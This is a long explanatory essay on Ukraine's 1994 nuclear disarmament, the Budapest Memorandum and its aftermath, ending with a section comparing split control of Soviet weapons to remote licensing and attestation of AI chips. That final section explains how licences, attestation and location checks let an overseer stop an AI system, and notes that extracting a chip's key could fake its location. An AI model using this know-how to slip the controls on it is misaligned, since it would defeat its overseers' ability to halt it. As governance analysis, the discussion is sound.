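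President Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January and found Kravchuk having second thoughts. Clinton warned him that backing out could badly damage relations with the United States, and Kravchuk gave way. The next evening, in Moscow, Clinton also had to dissuade Yeltsin from reopening the text. All three presidents signed on 14 January.

| Pifer's question | Answer in January 1994 | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
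| Security | Assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain, once Ukraine had joined the NPT and START was in force | No payment involved |
| Uranium in the strategic warheads | Reactor fuel, delivered while the warheads were leaving | Russia, with an American cash advance |
| Dismantling missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million in aid | United States |
| Where and how | Warheads in Russia, with Ukrainian monitors; silos and most other equipment in Ukraine | Russia for the warheads, with help from the advance; mainly the United States for the rest |

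An annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) set out the first exchange. Within ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would remove the warheads from all its SS-24 missiles and send Russia at least 200 warheads from its SS-19s and SS-24s.

Russia's atomic energy ministry had to spend money on Ukraine's fuel almost immediately, so the United States advanced it $60 million. Russia still bore the cost, because the advance would be deducted from its earnings under a separate contract, nicknamed "megatons to megawatts". Under that contract, the United States was buying reactor fuel made from 500 tons of Soviet weapons uranium. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, a report on a conference of former negotiators, credits the State Department adviser James Timbie with helping to arrange the advance.

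The $175 million came from the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which Congress spent part of the American defence budget on dismantling Soviet weapons. Washington had at first made this aid to Ukraine conditional on the Rada ratifying the Lisbon Protocol and approving NPT membership. In June 1993 it offered to start paying once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles, which Kravchuk's government could do without a parliamentary vote.

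Moscow was content for Kyiv to treat the missiles and bombers as Ukrainian, which Pifer points out spared Russia the expense of destroying them. Moscow never accepted that the warheads were Ukrainian.

### The unpublished letters

Two disagreements remained when the January talks in Washington ended. Ukraine was willing to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, but it did not want the Rada to know that they would leave much sooner than the seven years START allowed. Russia was willing to cancel some of Ukraine's energy debt as compensation for the uranium in the tactical weapons removed in 1992, but it would not say so publicly because other former republics might ask for the same. American officials suggested putting both promises in private letters between the presidents.

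The White House's *Trilateral Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia on Security Issues* (1994) records the exchange, at a meeting that lasted twenty minutes. When Clinton proposed going to sign the agreements, Yeltsin replied that they had to exchange the letters first. He had already called the letters part of the package and said that the weapons would leave within 28½ months, which runs to the end of May 1996. Pifer gives 24½ months, but this must be a slip, since he equates it with the same deadline of 1 June.

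The secrecy worked, at least at first. The Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* mistakenly reported that Ukraine would turn over its stockpile in seven years. The mistake was easy to make because the published annex gave seven years for eliminating the weapons as a whole but no deadline for the warheads, which were to leave "in the shortest possible time".

In early February Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on monthly schedules for the warheads and the fuel. They set the debt relief for the tactical warheads at $400 million to $520 million. The Belfer Center report describes this compensation as fuel too, but Pifer, who was on the American negotiating team, specifies that it was debt relief. Russia also agreed to let Ukrainian experts watch the dismantling and confirm that nobody reused the warheads, which Kyiv had wanted since the tactical withdrawal. Russian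 officers considered this access almost unprecedented and preferred to settle the details without Americans in the room.

### What each side risked

The annex's terms worked out to half a ton of low-enriched uranium per warhead, or an average of 10 tons for 20 warheads each month over the ten months.

If Russia had stopped deliveries after five months, Ukraine would have given up 100 warheads and received 50 tons of fuel. It would have lost the remaining fuel, but it would still have had about 1,800 strategic warheads and no reason to ship more of them. If Ukraine had stopped at the same point, Russia would have delivered the agreed fuel for 100 warheads and failed to get the rest. START would have stayed blocked, and Ukraine would have lost the security assurances and probably most of its American aid. The United States could still have recovered its $60 million as long as Russia kept selling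 it uranium.

Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads in March 1994, but the fuel from Russia did not begin to arrive until April, and Ukraine complained about the delay. At the annex's rate, Russia owed about 30 tons by the end of March. A Russian default would have been a real loss, but the 60 warheads were only about 3 per cent of the stock.

Removing the warheads from the SS-24s also left Ukraine with bargaining leverage. The annex required only 200 warheads of any kind to leave Ukraine in the first ten months, so at least 260 of the 460 removed from the SS-24s could have stayed in Ukrainian depots. A Ukrainian diplomat told Pifer that the Russians had taken the firing devices out of the stored warheads. If so, the warheads were of little use as weapons, but Russia still wanted them back.

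The later shipments had to be larger. If Ukraine had shipped only the minimum of 200 warheads by mid-November 1994, it would have had about 1,700 left to ship over the next eighteen and a half months, or some 92 a month. At the same amount of fuel per warhead, a month's delay in fuel deliveries would then have left Ukraine short 46 tons instead of 10. The actual schedule may have been more even, since 200 was a minimum.

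The tactical weapons were already in Russia, so Ukraine could press for compensation for them only by holding back strategic warheads. A dispute over this compensation, which took the form of debt relief, threatened to stop the final shipments in May 1996 before Moscow and Kyiv resolved it.

The security pledges could not follow a monthly schedule. Ukraine would receive them only after joining the NPT, so it shipped warheads for about nine months without them. From December 1994 it had the pledges, along with a shrinking stock of warheads it could withhold if Russia broke its commitments. Once the last warhead had left, no arrangement like the fuel exchange backed Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

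### The last train and the last silo

The last two trains carrying warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, a day before the secret deadline. Sources that date the removal to June are probably referring to the warheads' arrival in Russia or to the announcement. In *The Disintegration of the USSR*, Pifer and colleagues write that the warheads had reached Russia by June.

Destroying the missiles and silos took five years longer. By March 1994 the United States planned to give Ukraine $700 million, including money for economic and political reform as well as disarmament. According to the Belfer Center's report, the disarmament aid helped pay for dismantling missile complexes and bombers, moving the warheads, and building homes for officers who had lost their posts. The report counts all 44 bombers as dismantled, but Ukraine transferred some of them to Russia, along with some SS-19s, usually in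 return for debt relief.

In *Nuclear Disarmament of Ukraine*, Volodymyr Horbulin, who headed Ukraine's space agency in the early 1990s, dates the destruction of the last silo, near Pervomaysk, to 30 October 2001. Pifer's 2011 account gives the same month. The 2025 forum gives December 2001 for the elimination of delivery systems in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan together. These dates are compatible, because START's seven-year reduction period ended on 5 December 2001. Writing in the fifth year of the war that began in 2014, Horbulin says that the SS-24s from the destroyed silos were still in storage at Pavlohrad, in pieces.

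### Drafting the assurances

The security assurances took the longest to negotiate, although they changed the least. When Ukraine first asked for guarantees in 1992, James Baker was unenthusiastic because he feared that every former Soviet republic would want them. Timbie pointed out that any country joining the NPT as a non-nuclear state automatically received an American pledge not to attack it with nuclear weapons, with certain exceptions. Baker agreed to put such pledges into a document for Ukraine, provided that the United States made no new commitments.

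Timbie later added promises from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries had agreed to respect one another's borders. Washington thought it essential for Russia to give the same assurances. It brought in Britain because Britain, like the United States and Russia, is a depositary of the NPT, one of the governments that keep the treaty's official documents.

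Ukraine wanted a binding treaty, and its deputy foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, proposed one in July 1993. The Americans refused because a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval. State Department lawyers had the January 1994 document called a "statement" because "agreement" might sound binding. Diplomats gave the press two further reasons, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*: the West had refused NATO-style guarantees to Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and giving them to Ukraine would have looked like yielding to nuclear blackmail.

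The assurances in the Trilateral Statement were very close to a text that American and Ukrainian diplomats had discussed in late 1992. In the autumn of 1994 the negotiators added a promise to consult, which Pifer says was very important to Kyiv.

### The six paragraphs

The leaders of the United States, Russia, Britain and Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994. The three nuclear powers make promises in the first five paragraphs, and all four countries commit to consult one another in the sixth.

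| Paragraph | Promise | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Helsinki Final Act |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against its territory or political independence, and never to use weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise under the UN Charter | UN Charter and Helsinki Final Act |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests | Helsinki Final Act |
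| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Standard assurance to non-nuclear members of the NPT |
| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies in association with a nuclear-weapon state | Standard assurance to non-nuclear members of the NPT |
| 6 | To consult if a question arises about these commitments | New |

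In her interview with Giacomo, Budjeryn describes the Memorandum's promises as "basically copy-pasted" from older texts, apart from the consultation clause. The Memorandum's first paragraph is in one respect weaker than the January Trilateral Statement, because it omits the recognition that border changes "can be made only by peaceful and consensual means". But it specifically names Ukraine's borders, while the Statement referred to those of all the Helsinki states. Kyiv cared about this because Russian politicians were still claiming Crimea and Sevastopol.

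The Memorandum's second paragraph reaffirms an "obligation", while most of the others reaffirm a "commitment", because the UN Charter already legally bound Russia not to attack its neighbours. An attack would therefore be illegal even if the Memorandum were not a treaty. But the paragraph makes an exception for self-defence, which an attacker could invoke, and the Memorandum appoints no one to judge such a claim.

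The fourth paragraph is the only one that promises outside help, and it applies only where nuclear weapons are involved. Even then, the three powers need only "seek" action by the Security Council, where each has a veto, so Russia could block that action if it were the attacker.

A conventional invasion would therefore break the first two paragraphs but oblige the other signatories only to consult. The sixth paragraph gives Ukraine a recognised way to raise a complaint, but it does not set a deadline, specify who should call a meeting, or require the meeting to reach a decision. The Memorandum does not commit Britain or the United States to defend Ukraine, send it weapons or impose sanctions on a government that breaks its promises.

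Budjeryn says that the Ukrainian negotiators knew they had not got what they wanted. They had asked for a binding treaty or for stated consequences if anyone broke the pledges. They had in mind something closer to guaranteed neutrality than to membership of an alliance.

France and China gave Ukraine separate assurances, so Ukraine had assurances from all five permanent members of the Security Council. But neither country signed the Memorandum, and neither was bound by its commitment to consult.

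### "Assurance" and "guarantee"

American officials always spoke of "assurances", because "guarantee" suggested the kind of commitment the United States had made to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both, which translates as "guarantee". When the delegations compared the three versions of the Trilateral Statement in January 1994, the Americans stated for the negotiating record that "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts would have the meaning of the English "assurance", and the other two delegations confirmed this.

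Their understanding is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, but it concerned the January statement. Under the Memorandum's own terms, its English, Russian and Ukrainian texts are equally valid, and it contains no such explanation. "Guarantees" is therefore a correct reading of the official Ukrainian text.

The choice between "assurances" and "guarantees" in the Budapest Memorandum has received more attention than it deserves. The English text uses "assurances" only in the title. The six paragraphs list specific promises, and reading the title as "guarantees" would not add a promise to defend Ukraine.

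There is also a dispute over whether the document is legally binding. The American drafters meant it to be a political commitment, which Horbulin considers its one serious flaw. But Ukraine treated it as an international treaty and published it in a collection of its treaties.

### The accession law

In November 1994, Leonid Kuchma, who had defeated Kravchuk in the presidential election that July, persuaded the Rada to approve NPT membership. Russia objected that the law's assertion of Ukrainian ownership of the weapons left Ukraine's status unclear. American and British lawyers thought depositaries could interpret an ambiguous document and were ready to read the law as accession by a non-nuclear state, but Russia's lawyers were not.

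No American diplomat expected the Rada to vote again, so the United States proposed that Kuchma hand over the law with a diplomatic note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. American and Ukrainian officials agreed on the wording in the early hours of 5 December, shortly before the ceremony in Budapest. Kuchma delivered the papers, the four leaders signed the Memorandum, and an exchange of ratification documents brought START into force. According to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), Yeltsin's angry complaint about NATO expansion at the same summit overshadowed these events.

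The accession law also contained a reservation that if a nuclear power threatened or used force against Ukraine's territorial integrity, borders or political independence, or applied economic pressure to it, Ukraine would regard this as an exceptional circumstance that jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording echoes Article X of the NPT, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

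This gave Ukraine no right that other members lacked, because each member decides for itself whether such events have occurred. But it gave the nuclear powers notice of what Ukraine might treat as grounds for leaving. The acts it listed were much the same as those that Russia, Britain and the United States renounced in the first three paragraphs of the Memorandum. The Memorandum set no penalty for these acts, while Ukraine's law at least implied that withdrawal could be one.

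## The assurances since 2014, and whether keeping the weapons would have protected Ukraine

The only procedure the Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine if a signatory broke its promises was to ask for consultations. This worked at least once. Soldatenko (2025), in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum*, recalls that it helped settle a 2003 dispute between Ukraine and Russia over Tuzla, a small island off Crimea, with American diplomats taking part. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and refused to consult.

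### The Paris meeting

In February 2014 mass protests in Kyiv drove out Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's Moscow-backed president. Russian troops took control of Crimea, and Ukraine called for consultations. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, hosted them in Paris on 5 March. Britain's foreign secretary and Ukraine's acting foreign minister attended, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, declined.

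The UK government's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (2014) called on Russia to consult as it had promised, and asked for direct talks between Moscow and Kyiv and for international observers in Crimea and eastern Ukraine. It warned Russia of political and economic consequences but offered Ukraine no weapons or troops.

Britain and the United States also took the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia vetoed a resolution denouncing its actions. According to the Belfer Center report on the former negotiators' conference, this fulfilled the letter of the Memorandum. The two countries arguably did more than their limited commitments required, since the Memorandum promised Security Council action only for aggression involving nuclear weapons.

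Ukrainians had also heard spoken promises. In the Newsweek article *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, Averre (2026) quotes Steven Pifer, the former American negotiator, on what his side told Ukrainian officials who asked about a possible Russian violation. Washington would not send "the 82nd Airborne", an army parachute division, but it would "do things". The two sides never really discussed what those things would be. Pifer and his former Ukrainian counterpart, Borys Tarasyuk, both said at the conference that the United States and Europe should have done more. Washington did later train Ukrainian troops and supply lethal weapons, but it did not present this help as a duty under the Memorandum.

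Some Americans worried about the effect on other disarmament talks. *Honoring Neither the Letter Nor the Law* (2014), Brookings' reprint of a *Foreign Policy* article published two days after the Paris meeting, argued that a future assurance to Iran would carry little weight unless Washington honoured those it had given Ukraine. *Damage Control* (Budjeryn and Umland, 2021) argues more broadly that because the governments that gave the assurances are the NPT's depositaries, Russia's breach damaged the reasoning behind the treaty as well as European security.

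### Moscow's explanations

Russian officials gave several inconsistent defences. On 4 March 2014 Vladimir Putin argued that if the change of power in Kyiv was a revolution, it had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding agreements, according to Euromaidan Press' *Key issues of Putin’s Press Conference on Tuesday, March 4* (2014). Pifer replied in Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* that international agreements are between states, not governments. By Putin's logic, Russia would have to renew its agreements every time another country changed its government.

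The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) took a different position on 1 April. It said that Russia was still observing its obligation to respect Ukraine's sovereignty, which implies that the Memorandum applied. It blamed Ukraine's internal politics for the loss of Crimea and cited a referendum on 16 March in which, by its figures, 97 per cent had voted to join Russia. It added that Russia had never promised to force part of Ukraine to stay in the country. But the complaint against Russia was that it had used force, and its troops already controlled Crimea when the vote took place.

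In January 2016 Lavrov claimed that the Memorandum contained only one obligation, not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. That obligation is in the fifth paragraph, and he ignored the others, including some that his own ministry had acknowledged in 2014. The ministry had argued more carefully that only the nuclear pledge resembled the standard assurances to non-nuclear states, so Russia's actions in Crimea did not harm the NPT. The ministry's account of where the paragraphs came from is fair, but Ukraine had joined the NPT in return for all of them.

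Ukraine's foreign minister, Pavlo Klimkin, responded to Lavrov's claim by again proposing consultations, according to Charter 97's *Ukraine Seeks Consultations of Budapest Memorandum Signatories*. The memorandum's sixth paragraph applies when a situation "raises a question" about the commitments, and Klimkin argued that a Russian denial of them raised such a question.

On 19 February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the Memorandum's signatories, Euromaidan Press reports. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later. Putin invoked the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, the exception that the Memorandum's second paragraph allows. Soldatenko notes that, according to Zelensky, Ukraine's requests for joint consultations before and after the invasion went unanswered.

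### Whether the Memorandum is legally binding

Scholars of international relations mostly regard the Memorandum as high-level political commitments, not a binding treaty, according to E-International Relations' *Signed, Sealed and Irrelevant*. Soldatenko, a Ukrainian and New York lawyer, thinks the nuclear powers deliberately left open whether it was binding. They did not want clear legal obligations, but the Rada had agreed to join the NPT only if they gave guarantees in an "international legal document". An ambiguous text let each side describe it as it wished. He points out that the drafters could have stated that the Memorandum was not binding, as NATO and Russia did for their 1997 agreement.

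Much of Soldatenko's evidence comes from the Ukrainian text of the Memorandum, which has the same authority as the English. It provides that the Memorandum "enters into force upon signature", wording that the International Court of Justice treated as a sign of a binding agreement in a case between Somalia and Kenya. He rejects the American explanation of the word "guarantees" because Ukrainian and Russian do have a separate word for "assurances" (*zapevnennya* and *zavereniya*). He also cites the court's July 1994 ruling that the minutes of a meeting bound Qatar and Bahrain because the minutes listed commitments, whatever the two states had intended.

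Soldatenko is replying to Robert Lawless, a law professor at West Point, who considers the Memorandum a collection of one-sided pledges. That view is hard to reconcile with the sixth paragraph, in which all four states agree to consult. Lawless is more persuasive when he points out that the other paragraphs mostly reaffirm existing commitments and that State Department lawyers chose the English wording to avoid creating legal commitments. Soldatenko concedes that international courts have disagreed about how much reaffirmation matters.

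The signatories' later conduct does not settle whether the Memorandum is a treaty. The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) shows that Ukraine registered it as one on 2 October 2014. Britain and the United States did not object publicly, and in Paris they had spoken of "obligations". But Ukraine registered it almost twenty years after the signing and seven months after losing Crimea, so this is poor evidence of what the four governments meant in 1994. Russia has continued to deny that the Memorandum is a treaty. StopFake reports that Andrei Belousov, a Russian delegate to an NPT conference, called it "in essence a political declaration".

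A ruling that the Memorandum was binding would have limited effect. The UN Charter already forbade Russia to attack Ukraine, and Pifer and colleagues note that Russia also violated its 1997 friendship treaty with Ukraine, which was undoubtedly binding. The ruling would matter most for the promises to consult and to refrain from economic coercion, which had less legal support elsewhere. It would not oblige Britain or the United States to defend Ukraine.

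Russia's breach may also have given Ukraine a right to leave the NPT. Soldatenko thinks this right is clear because the Rada warned in 1994 that it would treat an attack by a nuclear power as a threat to Ukraine's supreme interests. He adds that Ukraine may lose the right once the fighting has definitely ended. The NPT also requires the events that justify withdrawal to relate to the treaty's subject matter. Ukraine can reasonably argue that they do, because Russia gave its promises in return for Ukraine's membership.

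### The anniversary and the talks of late 2026

On 5 December 2026, the 32nd anniversary of the signing, Ukraine's foreign ministry called the Memorandum one of the most painful lessons in international security policy and said Russia had marked the day with ballistic missile strikes on Kyiv. In the text carried by Ukrinform's *МЗС - у річницю Будапештського меморандуму* (2026), the ministry wrote that Ukraine had relied on "political commitments" and on leaders' assurances (*zapevnennya*). This wording is closer to the American reading of the Memorandum than to Soldatenko's. It also suits Ukraine's present aim of securing a binding promise, because the weakness of the 1994 promise is a good argument for one.

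Bill Clinton wrote the same day that Ukrainians "kept their word" and had every right to expect the other signatories to do the same, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026). In 2023 he had said he regretted persuading Ukraine to give up the weapons.

Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Averre that the Memorandum "was not doomed to fail" and that he would not have signed it otherwise. He said he had trusted Yeltsin and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin. But according to Euromaidan Press' *Budapest memorandum*, he said soon after the signing that if Russia went into Crimea the next day, "no one will raise an eyebrow". The two statements are compatible if he thought a Russian attack unlikely but expected no Western help if it came. His remark at the time is better evidence of how much he relied on the West.

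American envoys are now offering Ukraine guarantees outside NATO. Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law and envoy, has called them "Article 5-style", after the NATO treaty article that requires members to help an ally under attack. Article 5 lets each member decide what help to give, so a guarantee modelled on it could still let Washington do very little. Kuchma wants any new agreement to set out "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances".

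Zelensky also wants foreign troops in Ukraine. Focus's *Мир без гарантий или гарантии без мира* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the talks, quotes political scientists who fear a new Budapest Memorandum. Moscow opposes foreign troops and any NATO presence in Ukraine, according to Izvestia's *Расторгнуть контакт* (2026). Moscow also wants Ukraine to stay out of NATO and give up four eastern regions, and wants NATO to reduce its deployments in Eastern Europe to 1997 levels.

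Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian lieutenant general who worked on treaties at the defence ministry, told Averre that Russia does not want NATO to encircle it and needs security of its own. Pifer thinks some Russian proposals are workable, such as limits on intermediate-range missiles, but he warns that guarantees that meet Russia's conditions "will be meaningless for Ukraine". Foreign troops in Ukraine would make a promise of help harder to ignore, but Moscow refuses to allow them.

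European, Ukrainian and American officials reviewed the guarantees on 4 December and called on Russia to set a date for talks. *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, gives no terms for the guarantees. According to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026), the administration wants an agreement by January 2027. That deadline would leave little time to negotiate procedures as detailed as Kuchma's.

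### Mearsheimer and Miller

Many people have concluded from the war that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons. The American journal *Foreign Affairs* published arguments for and against keeping them in the summer of 1993, before the Rada ratified START.

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that only Ukraine's own nuclear weapons could reliably deter a Russian attack. He reasoned that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional weapons, and that no other state, including the United States, would give it a meaningful security guarantee. He also thought Ukraine was unlikely to surrender the weapons whatever Washington did, so the United States would do better to help it build a secure nuclear force.

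Steven Miller, a security specialist at Harvard, replied in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He doubted that keeping the weapons would make Ukraine safe. Ukraine would first have to gain control of them and build a force that could survive an attack, and Russia might act before Ukraine had finished. The attempt would also damage Ukraine's relations with Russia and the West, and weaken the NPT.

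Mearsheimer was right that Russia might attack and that nobody would promise to defend Ukraine, but he wrongly expected Ukraine to keep the weapons. The invasion does not refute Miller's case, because much of it concerned the dangers of building a deterrent, which Ukraine never tried to do.

### Whether Ukraine had a deterrent or could have built one

*Signed, Sealed and Irrelevant* contends that Ukraine would be a "much-feared nuclear power" today if it had "retained and made operational" a fraction of its arsenal. Retaining the weapons and making them operational were very different tasks. In 1994 Ukraine could not launch the missiles, and the ones best suited to remain in service could not hit Moscow.

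Yuri Kostenko, who led the politicians opposed to quick disarmament, believed that the weapons made Ukraine safer even though it could not use them. He may have been right for a time, since Russia could not be sure how long the locks would hold. But the same uncertainty gave Russia a reason to act before Ukraine broke them. The inherited warheads were due to expire by about 2003, so they could hardly have protected Crimea in 2014.

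Ukraine would have needed to make or rebuild warheads to have a deterrent by then. The historians Serhii Plokhii and Mary Sarotte, whom Soldatenko quotes, thought Ukraine's lack of operational control "did not matter much in the long run" because it had uranium, skilled engineers and missile factories. But building the plants it lacked would have taken years and billions of dollars.

Pifer thinks the political consequences would have been as serious, because Ukraine would have lost its partnerships with the United States and NATO, large Western aid programmes, and Western support for loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank while its economy was shrinking. Budjeryn writes that a Ukraine that had kept the weapons "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". In their Belfer Center report, she and Matthew Bunn predict that Russia would at least have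 tried to sabotage or take over a Ukrainian programme and might have used force, and that Ukraine might well have lost its independence.

The prediction that Ukraine would have been isolated is well founded, because Western governments had already tied recognition and aid to disarmament. The prediction that it would have lost its independence is more speculative. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons under sanctions and survived, although Ukraine, unlike them, relied on a hostile neighbour for its reactor fuel.

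It is also uncertain what a working Ukrainian deterrent would have prevented. It might well have deterred the invasion of 2022, when Russian forces advanced on Kyiv, since a government facing destruction can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. The threat would have been less believable in Crimea in 2014, where Russian soldiers without insignia took over with little fighting, because Ukraine would have had to risk its own destruction over part of its territory. Similarly, Russia's far larger arsenal did not stop Ukrainian troops from entering its Kursk region in August 2024.

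Russia's arsenal helped keep other countries' troops out of Ukraine. In *The Disintegration of the USSR*, Polina Sinovets endorses Budjeryn's argument that without this "nuclear shadow" the war would have been very different or would probably not have begun. Budjeryn still opposes a Ukrainian bomb, but the same evidence has led many Ukrainians to want one. She admits that persuading them otherwise has become "much, much harder".

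By the Memorandum's 25th anniversary in 2019, Ukrainian newspapers were calling it the greatest "treason" in the country's history. Soldatenko writes that in recent polls most Ukrainians supported the return of nuclear weapons in principle. Such polls do not measure opinion of the decision to give the weapons up, because a Ukrainian could want nuclear weapons now and still accept that the government in 1994 had no realistic way to keep them.

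### Whether Ukraine could have got a better price

Ukraine could also have disarmed on better terms. Pifer argues that Kyiv would almost certainly have sought firmer guarantees if it had foreseen what Russia would do. Soldatenko replies that Kyiv did repeatedly seek them. He quotes a Ukrainian draft treaty that would have required consultations on helping Ukraine remove a threat to its borders, and sanctions against the state responsible. Ukraine did not get such guarantees because the United States did not want to risk having to act on them, or to harm its relations with Russia.

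Ukraine almost certainly could not have obtained an American promise to fight for it, since Washington was then refusing one even to Poland. But the negotiators could have agreed on a commitment stronger than the Memorandum and short of a military guarantee. They might have set a deadline for consultations, or listed the sanctions Russia would face and the weapons Ukraine would receive after a Russian attack. If Russia had objected, the United States and Britain could have made such pledges separately, as France and China did with their own assurances.

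There is no proof that Washington would have agreed, and Ukraine's economic crisis limited how long it could hold out. But this is a more plausible missed opportunity than a Ukrainian deterrent, because it required no new warheads and no break with the West. American diplomats had already said they would "do things" if Russia broke its word, and Ukraine might have got written commitments to some of those things while it still held the warheads.

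Ukraine and the United States could also have done more after 1994. At the Belfer Center's conference, Ihor Smeshko, Ukraine's first military attaché in Washington, complained that the United States had never found a place for Ukraine in its strategy. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, replied in effect that Ukraine had failed to use two decades of peace to reform its political and defence institutions.

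## AI systems housed in one place and authenticated from another

Ukraine still depends on equipment that a foreign owner can restrict. In November 2026 Zelensky complained that restrictions on Starshield, a satellite network run by the American company SpaceX, were hampering Ukraine's drone defences. SpaceX denied throttling the network, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

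Control of an AI system can be split in the same way. A region may own the building where a model runs, pay for the electricity and employ the technicians, while a ministry or company elsewhere decides whether the model may keep running. The Soviet case shows how much a host can do without the codes, but because a computer service differs from a missile, the opposite lesson sometimes applies to AI.

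### The parts of an AI deployment

An AI service runs on chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), housed in a data centre that supplies power and cooling. The model consists of *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces. These are stored as files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model. Access keys and licences are data that the software or the chip checks before it will work. Updates are new versions of the weights or the software.

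| Part | What its holder can do | Nearest counterpart in Ukraine in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, power and staff | Run the machines, cut the power, keep visitors out | Physical custody and administrative control |
| Chips | Run this model or another one | Missiles and silos |
| Model weights | Run the model on any suitable chips, or copy it | Warheads |
| Keys and licences | Allow the system to run, or let it stop | The codes that unlocked the missiles |
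| Updates | Repair the system or change how it behaves | Servicing by Russian factories, and targeting |

These comparisons are inferred from how the two kinds of system work, and the one between licences and launch codes needs the most care. A Soviet launch needed two kinds of code, and an AI licence resembles only the one that unlocked the missile. Orders to the AI system come instead from its everyday users, such as a police dispatcher who enters an address. A launch code also released only a single act, while a licence permits everything the system does until the licence expires.

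Someone who holds only the licence can therefore stop the system but cannot make it do anything. Their position is closer to that of Kravchuk, who could veto other people's orders, than to Yeltsin's.

Control of updates gives much more power than control of licence renewal. If a ministry can install new weights or instructions without the host's agreement, it can make a dispatch system send patrol cars to one district last. This resembles choosing a missile's targets, which is part of operational control. A region worried about interference from the capital should therefore find out who controls the updates before it asks who renews the licence.

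### How remote authentication works

The chip first has to prove its identity. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and records a matching public key. Later, the licensor's server sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature against the public key. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply is useless. The chip can also sign a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which shows whether anyone has altered it. Engineers call this procedure *remote attestation*.

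The procedure depends on keeping the private key inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), building on 2024 work by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues, warns that anyone who extracted the key could make other chips pass as the original and so fake its location.

The server can check the chip's location by timing its reply, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, or 1,500 if the signal went by radio at the speed of light. A dishonest host can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster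 than light. Measurements from several servers narrow the area where the chip could be.

If the chip passes, the licensor sends it a signed licence that expires on a set date or after a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature and starts work. When the licence expires, the chip stops or runs slowly until a new one arrives. The restriction can cover the whole chip or only one model's weights, which the chip decrypts only while the licence is valid.

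An AI system could be authenticated from another place without a permanent connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists "offline licensing" among four mechanisms that could support AI regulation. Under this scheme, someone could carry the licence into the building on a memory stick. The chip would need a clock or counter that the host could not reset, or the host could use the same month's licence forever.

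The licensor can stop the machine by withholding the next permission, as with Kravchuk's oral code. The licensor does not have to reach the chip or send a command.

A long offline licence lets the host keep running the system after a quarrel, since the licensor cannot revoke a permission that the chip has already accepted. A short licence makes interruptions more likely because it leaves less time to repair a broken connection or office computer. If the host always renews halfway through, a 30-day licence leaves 15 days for repairs, while a one-day licence leaves 12 hours.

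### What exists in 2026

Governments and companies can already do a lot to locate and monitor chips, but much less to stop them remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes software location tracking, chip registries and commercial forms of attestation as feasible in the near term. It lists remote disablement, hardware off-switches and licences enforced by the chip as still needing research.

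NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, has a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on the machines that contain the GPUs, and NVIDIA says the tool's functions include attestation and checks on the machines' integrity. The tool was optional when NVIDIA announced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. These companies will use it to show American export officials which chips they have and where. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

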